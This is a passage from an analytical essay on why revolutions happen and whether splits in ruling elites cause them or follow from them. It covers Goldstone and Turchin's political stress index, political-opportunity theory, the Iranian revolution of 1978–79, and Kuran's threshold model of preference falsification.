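In this theory, population growth causes both conflict among elites and hardship among ordinary people. An elite split that comes before a revolt might therefore be another effect of population growth rather than the revolt's cause. Goldstone still gave elites and soldiers the larger role in the outcome. He argued that poor peasants supplied recruits, but that the uprisings became a fatal threat because unpaid troops deserted and provincial elites withdrew their allegiance.

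### The political stress indicator

In his doctoral thesis, Goldstone combined measures of elite competition, popular unrest and the state's financial troubles into a single number, the political stress indicator (PSI). He reports that England's PSI was low and stable before the seventeenth century, rose sharply to a peak in 1640–60 and then fell. Because he chose his measures knowing when the civil war had happened, the fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

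Peter Turchin, an ecologist who studied population dynamics before he took up history, adapted the index for industrial countries. His *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013) follows Goldstone in comparing revolutions to earthquakes, in which pressure builds up slowly until a sudden trigger releases it. The index measures only the pressure, not the trigger. Nobody could have predicted, for example, that a Tunisian fruit seller would start the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire.

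Turchin uses "elite overproduction" to mean that a society has more elites and would-be elites than positions for them. Some of the disappointed become radicals and form the counter-elite. In his version, overproduction starts with a surplus of labour. When workers outnumber jobs, wages fall behind the growth of the economy, employers keep the difference, and more people grow rich enough to seek elite status.

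The formula is:

PSI = MMP × EMP × SFD

| Part | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Mass mobilisation potential (MMP) | (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A | w is the worker's wage divided by GDP per head; N_urb/N is the share of the population living in cities; A is the share aged 20 to 29 |
| Elite mobilisation potential (EMP) | (1/ε) × E/(sN) | ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head; E is the number of elites; N is the population; s is the number of government employees per head of population |
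| State fiscal distress (SFD) | (Y/G) × D | Y is the state's debt; G is GDP; D is the level of public distrust in the state |

The elite part covers two kinds of competition. The term 1/ε rises when the average member of the elite gets poorer relative to the country as a whole. The product sN is the number of government posts, so E/(sN) is the number of elite members per post.

A hypothetical country of 1 million people has 10,000 elites and 5,000 government posts, and its average elite income is ten times GDP per head. Its EMP is 1/10 × 10,000/5,000, or 0.2. If the number of elites doubles to 20,000 while the population, GDP, total elite income and number of posts stay the same, the average elite income falls to five times GDP per head and the number of elites per post rises from two to four. Both changes raise EMP, which quadruples to 1/5 × 4, or 0.8.

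The figure of 0.8 has no meaning by itself because it depends on which posts are counted. Counting only the 2,500 best government posts would have made EMP go from 0.4 to 1.6, still a fourfold rise. Turchin says that only relative change over time matters, so he drops constants from the formula. PSI therefore has no threshold at which a revolution follows, and it can be used to rank two countries only if their figures come from the same kind of count.

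The formula also does not require a divided elite. A fourfold rise in debt raises PSI exactly as much as a fourfold rise in EMP, so the index can climb steeply while the elite stays the same. Goldstone is stricter and holds that a full crisis needs all three pressures at once. EMP measures how hard people are competing, which may lead to a split in the elite but does not amount to one. It would not show whether the losers had blocked the government, defected or taken up arms.

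### Forecasts of unrest

The economist Timur Kuran objected early on that Goldstone's book blurred explanation and prediction, as Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues (2017) report in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*. Kuran argued that once a revolution has happened, people notice the facts that fit it and forget the ones that do not. The obvious way to answer this objection is to make a forecast and see whether it comes true.

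In 2010, Turchin forecast many crises around 2020 in the rich countries, including the United States. Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *CRISES AVERTED*, call this forecast "lamentably accurate" and cite a retrospective assessment that Turchin published with Andrey Korotayev in 2020. Turchin is also one of Hoyer's co-authors, so he helped assess his own forecast in both works. But Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), who had no part in the forecast, also accept in *Political Stress Index of Poland* that the model predicted the unrest in the United States. They seem right, since the country had mass protests and riots in the summer of 2020, and a crowd stormed the Capitol the following January.

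Still, this is a single success, and "unrest" is an easy prediction to fulfil. No government fell, and Goldstone had not expected one to. In 1991 he warned that the United States was following early modern states in its selfish elites and its deficits, but he thought it faced a loss of international standing, not state breakdown. The forecast is good evidence that these pressures raise the level of conflict, but it provides little evidence about whether they bring down states.

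Ortmans and colleagues calculated the index for Britain from 1960 to 2015. Goldstone reads their results as fairly flat until 2009 and then climbing steeply, and he takes this to pinpoint a British crisis that included the vote to leave the European Union. Counting a referendum as a success for a theory first built to explain the English civil war stretches the meaning of "crisis" a long way.

### When the pressure rises and the state survives

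The theory has difficulty explaining nineteenth-century Britain, whose population grew faster than any other in Europe but which had no revolution in 1830 or 1848. Goldstone at first explained this by Britain's early industrialisation. Donagh Davis and Kevin Feeney then pointed to emigration, which took both workers and ambitious young men to the colonies and the United States on a scale that no other European country matched. Goldstone conceded that he had given this too little weight. The amendment is sensible, since a surplus of claimants matters less if they can leave, but he made it only after the theory had failed to fit the case.

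Hoyer and colleagues looked for more such cases in an earlier sample of 168 historical crises. For each crisis, they had counted how many of fifteen bad outcomes, such as civil war or the assassination of a ruler, the society suffered. The results ranged from a palace coup or less to complete collapse. Four societies showed the usual pressures and early violence but came through comparatively well: early Republican Rome, England in the early and middle nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era. Their governments reformed in time, though some also relied on colonies and repression.

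Turchin estimates that about three-quarters of past societies in this condition went on to some violent breakdown, so even by the theory's own account, high pressure is not sufficient for revolution. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not predict what form a crisis will take or how bad it will be. Goldstone had allowed for this. In a passage that Hartley (2024) quotes in *State Crisis Theory*, he wrote that elites may shore up the state, reformers may correct its injustices, or the crisis may end in a coup. He added that conflict between the state and elites "may open the doors to popular uprisings".

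Skocpol argued that Alexander II could free the serfs because career officials without estates ran his administration. If she was right, Goldstone's theory of competition for posts may help predict when a state will come under strain, while Skocpol's account of the relation between officials and landowners may help predict whether it can relieve that strain through reform.

### Poland and the impossible elites

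Stachowiak and Pasek carried out the most thorough test of the index by applying Turchin's equations to Poland. Using partial data going back to 1950, they calculated a PSI that agreed remarkably well with the fall of communism. For recent years, it showed no sign of a coming revolt.

Few countries have good historical counts of their elites, so Turchin estimated the numbers from wages. In his model, people move into the elite when relative wages fall below a set level and out of it when wages rise above that level. Stachowiak and Pasek applied the model to Poland. When they assumed that elites made up 10 per cent of the population in 1990, the model put the share at 2 per cent by 2020. When they matched the model to the measured figure for 1998, it produced a negative share for 2020. With a longer run of data, it put the elite at 93 per cent of the population in the 1990s.

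The results also depended heavily on two settings that Turchin had barely explained. One of them governs how fast people move between the classes, and he had used 0.002 in one place and 0.1 in another. Stachowiak and Pasek also found that the elite component dominates the index, partly because the elite share enters it twice, as in the worked example above. The good fit with 1989 therefore depends mainly on the component that gives impossible numbers. They reasonably think the model deserves more work, with a different interpretation of the "elite" variable. Until someone does that work, the Polish result is poor evidence that a surplus of elites helped to end communism.

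They also tried counting elites directly, from official figures on managers, doctors, lawyers, professors and similar occupations. This gives believable numbers but creates another problem, which they do not discuss. The count leaves out people who wanted such jobs and failed to get them, and the theory is about those people.

### Who counts as elite?

Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* criticises Turchin's definition of the elite most forcefully, accusing him of shifting between two meanings. Sometimes he means the well-off, as when he calculates that their number in the American South roughly tripled every decade from 1840 to 1870, and sometimes he means holders of rare positions such as elected office. The essay quotes Francis Fukuyama's review of Turchin's latest book, which found that the category may include the top 1 per cent of earners, the top 10 per cent or every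 professional with a degree.

The essay argues that, on the broad meaning, the theory is false of today's United States. Households headed by graduates have a median income of $117,600, against $80,610 for all households, and only about 5 per cent of recent graduates are unemployed. On the narrow meaning the theory is true, but it always has been, since there have never been enough jobs for aspiring poets and professors. Most of those who fail to get such jobs find decent work elsewhere. The essay contrasts them with South Korea's law graduates in 1960, who outnumbered the available openings by about eighteen to one, according to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's estimate.

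It also calls the theory unfalsifiable, partly because Turchin's two American eras of instability, from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to the present, cover most of the time since 1850. This seems inconsistent with its other charge, that the theory is false on one definition, because the theory must then be testable on that definition. The real problem is that Turchin does not settle on a definition before he looks at the data, so a critic who refutes one version can always expect another.

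In an interview with Gultasli, in *Professor Goldstone* (2025), Goldstone said that a growing number of qualified people is harmless, and can be good, as long as demand for them grows too. Elite overproduction begins when the number of elite positions stagnates or shrinks while the number of people who feel entitled to them keeps rising. Its visible sign is a sharp fall in social mobility. In the United States, he said, more than 85 per cent of people born in the 1940s and 1950s earned more in their twenties than their parents had, compared with fewer than half of those born in the 1990s and early 2000s.

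Critics can at least check this. But the figure covers everyone, including factory workers, so it would fall if economic growth slowed for the whole population, even if elite posts were as easy to get as ever. The Norwich study came closer to what the theory requires, because it followed particular occupational groups and then examined which of them produced the radicals.

### Professionals displaced by AI

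In late 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Turchin applied the idea to artificial intelligence. His argument is about people who lose their jobs to AI. Whether the index applies to AI systems that themselves rule is a separate question. American men without degrees had lost ground since the 1970s, he wrote, but could do little about it except vote for outsiders such as Donald Trump, because popular anger needs organisers from a breakaway elite. He argued that AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise.

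Turchin worried most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, and the United States had 4 lawyers per 1,000 people in 2010, up from 1.5 in 1970. Starting salaries had already split into two groups, with about a quarter of new law graduates earning around $190,000 and about half earning around $60,000. Many in the lower-paid group had heavy debts. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He expected a large destabilising shock over roughly a decade and doubted that American politics could manage it.

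The argument avoids one objection to his earlier work, that disappointed American graduates have usually found another comfortable job, because AI could take the second-choice jobs as well as the first. It is unclear whether displaced lawyers would turn to revolution or retrain, and his index might not help to settle the question. If statisticians count elites by occupation, as in the Polish study, a lawyer who loses her job drops out of E. Losing the low earners raises the average income of the remaining elite, and EMP falls while the counter-elite is growing.

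## How political-opportunity theory explains the effect of a split

Skocpol and Goldstone mainly explain why states weaken and elites quarrel. They say less about how these quarrels help ordinary people, who don't benefit from them directly. Scholars of protest have tried to explain this link with the idea of political opportunity, meaning a feature of the political setting that makes collective action more likely to succeed or reduces the risk and effort involved. A split in the ruling elite is one of their standard examples.

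These scholars worked mostly on protest in democracies, where protesters usually want a new policy rather than a new form of government. Some of their findings apply to revolutions better than others.

### From city halls to a general theory

In *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (1972), the political scientist Peter Eisinger argued that some cities had more protest than others partly because of what he called the structure of political opportunities, meaning the openings and barriers that a city's government presented to its residents. Protest might be most common where government was closed, because excluded groups had no other way to be heard. It might instead be most common where government was partly open, because people could see that it might give way but found the usual channels too slow.

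Eisinger's team read six months of newspapers from 1968 for 43 cities and found 120 protests against local government, excluding riots, campus protests and protests against the Vietnam War. The results better fitted the view that protest is most common where government is partly open. But Eisinger compared cities at one point in time and did not follow any of them as its government became more open. He also focused more on how city government was set up, such as how aldermen were elected, than on quarrels among the powerful.

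Tilly brought elites into the theory with the "polity model" in his 1978 book, which divides organised groups by their access to government. Members of the polity have routine access to officials and public resources, while challengers do not. Tilly listed coalitions between members and challengers, together with control of substantial force, as immediate causes of a revolutionary outcome. In this model, a split matters because it gives some members a reason to seek partners outside the polity.

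The sociologist Doug McAdam applied similar ideas to the American civil rights movement in a 1982 book. *Dynamics of Contention* (2001), by McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly, summarises his argument. As the southern cotton economy declined, many black southerners moved north, where they could vote and presidential candidates needed their support. Others moved to southern cities, where black churches, colleges and civil rights chapters gave them a base for organising. McAdam thought that, besides opportunity, people needed organisations and had to come to believe that they could change their situation.

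The national elite was openly divided over race well before the mass movement began. President Truman appointed a committee on civil rights in 1946, and southern Democrats revolted against their own party in 1948. The movement's mass phase began with the Montgomery bus boycott in December 1955.

Tarrow's *National Politics and Collective Action* (1988) described how such studies had brought politics back into a field that had focused on activists' attitudes, organisations and identities. His book *Power in Movement* (1994) turned the idea into a general theory. He argued that people join movements in response to political opportunities and then create new opportunities by acting. Groups with mild grievances may therefore mobilise while groups with deep grievances stay quiet.

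By 1996 McAdam could offer what he called a "highly consensual" list of four dimensions of opportunity. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, sets out a longer list of Tarrow's that gives the reasoning behind several of them:

- **Wider access to politics.** People who previously had no way into politics gain one.
- **Elite divisions.** The authorities do not unite to suppress protest.
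- **Elite allies.** Protesters find powerful and sympathetic supporters.
- **Declining repression.** A movement has room to grow and keep going.

These four dimensions overlap. Protesters can hardly have an ally in the elite unless the elite disagrees about them, and repression may decline because the authorities are divided. If a historian finds three of the dimensions before a revolt, all three may be evidence of the same split.

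### What a split can do for people below

A split in the elite might help people below it by paralysing repression, leading one faction to recruit them, bringing them supplies from insiders, or signalling that the government is weak.

Repression is paralysed when the authorities cannot agree to use force, or when those nearest the scene do not want to. A split has this effect only when it divides people whose consent is needed to use force. A dispute between a finance minister and the central bank may not affect the police at all, and a split could even make repression harsher if one faction alone commands the army. Tarrow (2016), in a later edition of *Power in Movement*, describes how police stood by in December 1992 while Hindu nationalists demolished the Babri mosque at Ayodhya, in northern India. The central government had earlier resisted a ruling that opened the disputed site to Hindus,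 but the police answered to the state government, whose ruling party had campaigned for a temple there.

Recruitment occurs when a faction looks for outside support against its rivals. It works only if the people below have something the faction needs, such as votes, labour or fighters, and if the faction fears its rivals more than its new partners. Black voters in northern cities met the first condition. According to McAdam and colleagues, the Kennedy administration long hesitated because it feared losing white southerners, but it had a very thin majority in Congress and eventually decided that black votes were worth the risk. Black southerners whom local officials kept off the electoral rolls had much less to offer a president.

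A patron can also withdraw its backing. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew while the Labour Party backed it. Goldstone cites research by Diarmuid Maguire showing that once Labour turned against the campaign, it lost its chances of success and its support.

Insiders may instead supply money, arms or protection without planning to use the movement. They need resources that the government cannot seize and a way to deliver them, and the recipients need enough organisation to use them. The Parisian militiamen who took the Bastille had such help from the Gardes Françaises. The bookseller Siméon-Prosper Hardy wrote in his journal that they took it in less than three hours with grenadiers from the regiment behind them. But this help came from soldiers rather than the ruling elite, so it did not depend on a split.

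Tarrow calls outside funding a lifeline where repression stops a group from raising its own money, but warns that it tempts leaders to neglect their followers. He was writing about foundations and international bodies, but a rich patron inside the regime would create the same temptation. He also cites evidence that foundations supported the American civil rights movement mainly in its moderate phase, in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and not when it was most insurgent. Their funding therefore cannot explain why the movement began.

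The signal mechanism does not require contact between the elite and the people. An open quarrel within the elite suggests that the government is weak, and each person becomes more willing to protest because they expect others to do so. This works only if the quarrel is public and people take it as a sign of weakness. If a ruler purges his rivals in a week, people may reasonably conclude that the government is strong.

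Goldstone's research on prison riots suggests that a quarrel among authorities can also make protest seem justified. He found that inmates rioted when wardens were in conflict with courts, governors or their own staff. At Rikers Island in New York, guards went on strike, but inmates rioted only after the strike ended, when they learned that the settlement would weaken or withdraw a rule limiting the guards' power to discipline them. If they had rioted because the guards were unable to stop them, the strike would have been a better time. Goldstone argues that inmates felt entitled to protest because some of the authorities had already told them that their conditions were wrong.

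Whether revolts need a split depends on which mechanism is at work. A movement with its own money, weapons and organisation can do without elite patrons, and people may rise without a signal from above if they are desperate enough, but they would still have to face the army. The argument that a split is necessary therefore rests mostly on the claim that it paralyses repression, which a mutiny of conscripts can also do.

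### Hard-liners and soft-liners

In their 1986 book on transitions from authoritarian rule, the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter claimed that every such transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime. The main division is between hard-liners, who think authoritarian rule can and should continue, and soft-liners, who are willing to loosen it.

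O'Donnell and Schmitter, quoted in Biekart (2015), say that hard-liners and soft-liners may be indistinguishable at first, since future soft-liners may be just as ready to use repression. They change as they realise that the regime will eventually need some kind of electoral approval, and that it cannot wait too long before granting enough freedom to satisfy at least part of the domestic opposition and of international opinion.

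On this account, soft-liners are already thinking about the opposition when they break with their colleagues, so the prospect of protest may help cause the division. The words "directly or indirectly" make the claim hard to refute, because almost any earlier quarrel could count.

The evidence was thin too. Schmitter, in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, recalls that he and O'Donnell had almost no literature to draw on and mostly "ransacked" case studies by other members of their project. Studies of transitions also share the weakness of Brinton's book, since they leave out divided regimes that survived.

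*Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* offers a more precise version, placing the first critical threshold at the point where a group inside the ruling bloc seeks support from outside it. By this standard, members of a regime could quarrel privately for years without starting a transition. A wave of popular mobilisation often follows such an appeal, and it may extend beyond the partners the group had in mind.

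Goldstone later limited the claim further, to decaying authoritarian regimes such as the Shah's Iran and Gorbachev's Soviet Union, where he accepted that elite divisions and allies seem essential for protest to emerge. Once a country has democratic institutions, he argued, protest is a normal part of politics and does not require a split among elites. This restriction is sensible, but it requires a way to identify a "decaying" regime other than by its divisions.

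A division also does not determine what follows. Of the 85 authoritarian regimes that ended between 1974 and the late 1990s, only 30 gave way to democracies that survived (leaving aside some newly created states). Other scholars dispute that the division comes first, arguing that protest often divided the regime.

### Trivially true or too narrow?

The sociologists Goodwin and Jasper made the best-known attack on political-opportunity theory in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (1999). They argued that its supporters face a dilemma in defining "opportunity". If the term covers everything that affects people's chance to act together, movements need opportunities by definition. If it covers only a short list of political conditions, the list fails to explain many actual movements.

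They found evidence for this in the work of the theory's own supporters. McAdam's list of four appeared in a volume whose other contributors added to it. Anthony Oberschall, writing on the revolts of 1989 in Eastern Europe, added the legitimacy of the state, the international environment and short-term events such as failed reforms. In a separate study of American opposition to US policy in Central America, Christian Smith counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity. But the movement was protesting against Reagan's policy there, so its grievance had also become an opportunity.

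Goodwin and Jasper also pointed out that the same condition can have opposite effects. Indiscriminate state violence in Central America at first brought more people into opposition, and in Nicaragua it helped bring down the Somoza dictatorship. The American gay rights movement grew rapidly in the months after the Stonewall riot of June 1969, when Richard Nixon had recently become president, ending a long period of Democratic dominance. McAdam himself admitted that expanding opportunities could hardly explain the movement's growth.

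Their criticism weakens a general theory of movements more than it weakens the claim that revolts fail against a united elite. The claim about revolts does not have to explain why the gay rights movement arose in 1969, and it is not trivial as long as a split in the elite can be observed separately from the revolt.

In their own table of the conditions that movements face, Goodwin and Jasper also kept the theory's assumption that movements usually have little or no effect on shifts in elite alliances. If that assumption is wrong, a revolt might create the split that helps it win.

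Some defenders replied by measuring opportunity more carefully, as Meyer and Minkoff (2004) urged. In *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003) analysed the annual frequency of protest and found evidence that divided government created opportunities. By contrast, Nella Van Dyke's study of American student protest from the 1930s to the 1990s, which Goldstone summarises, found that protest was less frequent when different parties held a state's governorship and legislature than when Democrats held both.

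Neither result is much evidence about revolution, because both studies treat divided party control as elite division. Divided control is an ordinary outcome of elections in the United States. It sometimes blocks legislation, but the losers do not usually dispute the winners' right to govern, and the police keep obeying orders.

### From opportunities to perceptions

In *Beyond Structural Analysis*, McAdam (2001) took up Goodwin and Jasper's charge that the theory was biased towards fixed structures, and argued for a more dynamic approach. In *Dynamics of Contention*, he, Tarrow and Tilly went further and criticised the model they had helped to build. They thought it was too static and worked better for single movements than for long conflicts with many sides. In their view, it gave too much weight to opportunities and too little to threats because it came from the relatively open American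 politics of the 1960s. They also thought it concentrated on how conflicts begin and neglected their later stages.

McAdam, Tarrow and Tilly's main change was to replace objective opportunities with what they called the attribution of opportunity or threat. On this account, an opening brings people into the streets only if they can see it and regard it as one. The same applies to people in power. White segregationists saw federal reform and black activism as a double threat and organised against both, while federal officials weighed the votes they might win against those they might lose. Each side was reacting to what it thought the others would do. The three also looked for recurring mechanisms instead of universal conditions, in keeping with Tilly's comparison of revolutions to traffic jams.

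The revision helps to explain why people sometimes rise against a government that is not divided, as Charles Kurzman argued Iranians did in 1978. But it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers need evidence of what people believed before they acted, such as diaries, leaflets or interviews from the time. Without that evidence, they can only infer from the revolt that people saw an opportunity, and then use that perception to explain the revolt. A mistaken belief that the government is divided can also bring out protesters, but it does not by itself stop loyal troops from firing on them.

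Goldstone proposed replacing the idea of an opportunity structure with that of a movement's "external relational field", which includes rival movements, officials at every level, different elites, the wider public, prevailing values, and events such as wars. In this approach, the effect of an elite division depends on the rest of the field. Goldstone acknowledged that this could look like a "kitchen sink full of all possible factors". His approach probably suits the history of a single movement better than a list of four dimensions does, but it rules out much less unless the researcher says beforehand which relationships will make a split help the movement.

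More usefully, he proposed separating the emergence of movements from their success. In a sample of 53 American movements between 1800 and 1945, he found that founding dates were statistically indistinguishable from random, but first policy successes clustered around wars and economic crises, when the federal government particularly needed broad support. This resembles recruitment, because ordinary people gained when elites needed something from them. But a government can need support in wartime even when its leaders are united, so the need for support may matter more than a split among leaders.

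Goldstone also described two cases in which division did not help, drawn from Heidi Swarts's study of church-based movements that were trying to change local policy in San Jose and St. Louis. San Jose's centralised government was hostile at first, but the movement there won funding for a pilot project, and when it proved popular the government adopted and expanded it. In St. Louis, the movement had powerful allies in the downtown government, but leaders of the separate suburban governments opposed it, and nobody could deliver what it wanted.

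A movement that wants a government to do something is better off with one that can act. Revolutionaries who want to replace the government don't need it to deliver anything, so the kind of division that defeated the St. Louis churches might have suited them well.

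## The critics' case that revolt can divide the elite

Critics of political-opportunity theory argue that revolt can divide the elite. The theory's proponents mostly take quarrels among the powerful as given and ask how ordinary people use them. In the critics' account, protest begins while the ruling elite is united and the police still obey, and it grows because each large turnout persuades more people to come to the next one. The government then has to use force week after week against crowds that include its soldiers' neighbours and its officials' children. Ministers and generals start to disagree about whether to shoot or bargain, and some of them approach the opposition. The protests have then split the elite before the government falls.

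The critics can also build on Geddes's objection to Skocpol that the structural conditions for revolution occur far more often than revolutions do. Bueno de Mesquita repeats this objection in a 2010 article on revolutionary leaders. If it is right, something else must help to decide which weak states fall, and perhaps some strong ones fall too.

### Iran, 1977–79

Iran is the critics' best case. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) recounts in *Sparks and Prairie Fires* that in September 1977 the CIA judged the country an island of stability and its ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, very secure. Some liberal opponents thought they saw an opening that year, but in November the Shah cracked down on them.

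In January 1978 police shot at protesters in Qom, a centre of religious learning. The protesters were angry about a newspaper attack on Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric and opponent of the Shah. Shi'a custom calls for mourning forty days after a death, and the mourning ceremonies became new protests. Troops killed more people, which led to further ceremonies. Neither side thought the monarchy was in danger. In the spring Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah would manage to end the unrest, and in June the Shah still regarded the demonstrators as a fanatical fringe.

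The marches grew much larger in late summer. On 8 September, hours after the government declared martial law, troops fired into a crowd in Tehran and killed scores of people. Strikes then spread into a general strike that reached the oil industry. In November the Shah appointed a military government, but *The Persians*, a history of Iran, also quotes him telling Iranians that he had "heard the message of the revolution" and promising constitutional rule. On a religious holiday in December, about 8 million people, roughly a fifth of the population, marched against a regime that *The Iranian Revolution Then and Now* calls "still-formidable".

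The Shah left the country on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned on 1 February. Air force technicians in Tehran mutinied on 9 February, and civilians armed themselves. On 11 February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and the monarchy fell the same day.

*How the Shah's Imperial Army Failed to Protect the Pahlavi Dynasty in 1979* dates the army's failure to January 1979, when senior officers who had worked under the Shah's direct orders could not perform their duties effectively after he left. Trouble in the lower ranks started a little earlier. Desertions rose in December, and during that month's great marches soldiers at the Lavizan barracks in Tehran shot some of their own officers. Both dates come most of a year after the shootings in Qom, and after the general strike. The army's collapse helps to explain why the revolution succeeded, but it cannot explain why the revolt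 began or spread.

### Skocpol's revision

The Shah fell in the year Skocpol published *States and Social Revolutions*, in which she quoted the American abolitionist Wendell Phillips: "revolutions are not made; they come." Iran didn't fit that view, and in *Rentier State and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution* (1982) she admitted that the revolution had surprised her as much as anyone. A passage quoted in *Skocpol on the 1979 Revolution in Iran* (2014) lists her difficulties. Rapid modernisation seemed to have caused the revolution, an explanation she had rejected for other countries. An army and police force of more than 300,000 men had become ineffective without a defeat in war or pressure from abroad. And if a mass movement had ever deliberately "made" a revolution, it had done so in Iran.

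Skocpol kept part of her theory. Iran was a rentier state, meaning that it lived on oil income from abroad and did not depend on taxing its own people. The Shah therefore had little need of any social class, and no class had much reason to save him. Shi'a Islam provided the opposition with leaders, networks and a tradition of martyrdom, which helped people keep facing the army until soldiers began to waver.

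Even so, this is a large concession, since in her earlier cases the state had broken down first. The structural argument is left with the weaker claim that the Shah's state was brittle.

### Protest without signs of weakness

The sociologist Charles Kurzman went further in 1996, arguing that Iranians had acted on an opportunity they saw in the opposition's growth, not in any weakening of the state. They thought the opposition might win, even though they still believed that the state could kill them. He restated the case in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* (2004).

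His evidence concerns what people thought at the time. He found that a few liberals, and Khomeini in one speech, mentioned an opening in 1977, but he found no such remarks after the November crackdown. He also found much evidence that in 1978, as protest spread across the country, people feared the state and protested anyway. One writer recalled that his brother, after a telephone call, warned the family that troops would shoot from rooftops and helicopters the next day. Khomeini's representatives in Tehran kept no minutes until after the victory, in case the authorities found them.

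Iranians paid close attention to one another. A worker near Isfahan spoke up once he was "certain that the people were not for the shah". In November 1978 the Shah's security police reported that everyone was asking everyone else what would happen. Kurzman also cites surveys of a Dutch union campaign, a West German anti-nuclear movement and the East German revolution of 1989, in which people who expected a larger turnout were more likely to take part.

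Kurzman makes a strong case against the idea that Iranians rose because they saw the state weaken. His case is also a problem for Goldstone, who counted the Shah's Iran among the decaying regimes where protest seems to need a divided elite. But fear of a state doesn't prove that the state was strong, because frightened people can overestimate a government. The better evidence of strength is that troops obeyed orders to shoot in September.

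Kurzman also rejects some of Skocpol's revision. He asks why, if Shi'a Islam disposed people to revolt, they agonised over whether to join and had to invent new rituals. Parsa's *Social Origins of the Iranian Revolution* treats the mosques as safe gathering places, but Kurzman found that leading clerics had turned protesters away and that the radicals never felt safe there. On his account, the revolutionaries took over most of the mosques as a result of mobilising.

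Kurzman ultimately concludes that the confusion of a revolution may make it impossible to explain, and his book on Iran offers what he calls an "anti-explanation". This goes too far for the critics' purposes, because their claim that revolt splits elites is also an explanation.

### Hidden preferences and a crowd of ten

Kuran's theory explains how a government can look secure to everyone, including its enemies, shortly before it falls. People who dislike the government hide their opinion while the opposition seems weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Each person sees only how others act in public, so nobody knows how many would change sides if it were safer.

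In the 1989 version of the model, a person compares two sums. S is the share of society the person expects to side openly with the opposition, and x is how much the person privately favours the opposition, on a scale from 0 to 1.

- Siding with the opposition is worth F(S) + N(x).
- Siding with the government is worth f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are the benefits supporters get from belonging to each side, such as companionship and status, and each grows with the size of its side. N is the value of living by one's own opinion. Kuran leaves out the hope of changing the government because one person among millions has almost no effect on the outcome.

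In the simplest case, F(S) = S, f(1 − S) = 1 − S, and N(x) = x. The person then joins the opposition when S + x ≥ (1 − S) + (1 − x), which reduces to S ≥ 1 − x. Someone with a private support of 0.8 therefore has a threshold of 20 per cent, meaning that they join once 20 per cent of society has done so.

Kuran's *Now Out of Never* (1991) applies the idea to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. The table shows how many protesters each of ten people needs to see before joining.

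| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

On Monday person 1 protests alone, because everyone else will join only if at least two people are already protesting. Overnight the police arrest person 2's cousin, and person 2 now needs only one companion. On Tuesday person 2 joins person 1. With two people protesting, person 3 joins, then person 4, and so on until nine people are in the street. Average private support for the opposition has risen only from 0.53 to 0.54, so even an honest secret poll would have shown almost no change.

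The same arithmetic explains why most protests fail. A cascade has to meet a condition at every step, and *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) stresses that it stops if any one of these conditions fails. If person 5 in the table needed six protesters instead of four, Tuesday's crowd would stop at four. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) describes populations so moderate that too few people join early for a cascade to start.

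The table also assumes that everyone can see everyone else. *Modeling Revolutions in Networked Societies* (2025), a mathematical study inspired by Tunisia, drops that assumption. It finds that rebellion rises gradually if people's ties stay fixed or new ones soon lapse, but can jump if active people form lasting new ties. In Tunisia, trade unions, parties and social movements built such ties after the first protests.

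Eastern Europe gives Kuran some support. Stephen Kotkin points out in *Uncivil Society* that Poland had by far the best-organised opposition, but the huge street protests of 1989 took place in East Germany and Romania, which had little organised opposition. This is much easier to explain if crowds need only a visible start than if they need organisations first.

Kurzman objects that Kuran's model treats private preferences and thresholds as fixed, whereas in Iran people changed their minds during the revolution. Mehdi Bazargan, a veteran liberal, still favoured a constitutional monarchy in early September 1978. In October he visited Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the Shah's offer of free elections. Khomeini refused, and Bazargan joined him anyway. A defender of Kuran could say that Bazargan's threshold had moved. But if researchers can learn people's thresholds only from who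 joined, the model describes the revolution without predicting it. Kuran accepts that revolutions will keep surprising people, which is probably true but is a weak test of his model.

### Officials hide their opinions too

In Kuran's model, a lieutenant stationed in the capital has more weight than a peasant in a remote region. If person 1 in the table is such a lieutenant and counts for 20 per cent of society instead of 10, his defection alone meets the 20 per cent that persons 2 and 3 were waiting for. The crowd then grows to nine again, even though everyone's threshold is the same as on Monday.

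Officials also have more reason than most people to hide their doubts, because a careless remark can end a career. A cabinet may therefore look united when half its members privately want the ruler to go. The ruler may not know of their discontent. Homa Katouzian (2009), in *The Iranian Revolution at 30*, says that the Shah believed he was highly popular, partly because nobody, however senior, could criticise his policies and he relied on sycophantic reports.

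Once the opposition looks likely to win, officials who still support the regime have to hide it. According to a summary of Kuran's 1991 article, reposted under the title *Ronald Reagan Tells a Joke About Buying a Car in the Soviet Union*, communist officials gave in to the opposition in 1989 partly because supporting the old order had become dangerous. Some of them were presumably loyal communists until the last week. If so, the crowds would have caused their defection rather than exposed an older split.

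### Protest as a signal to insiders

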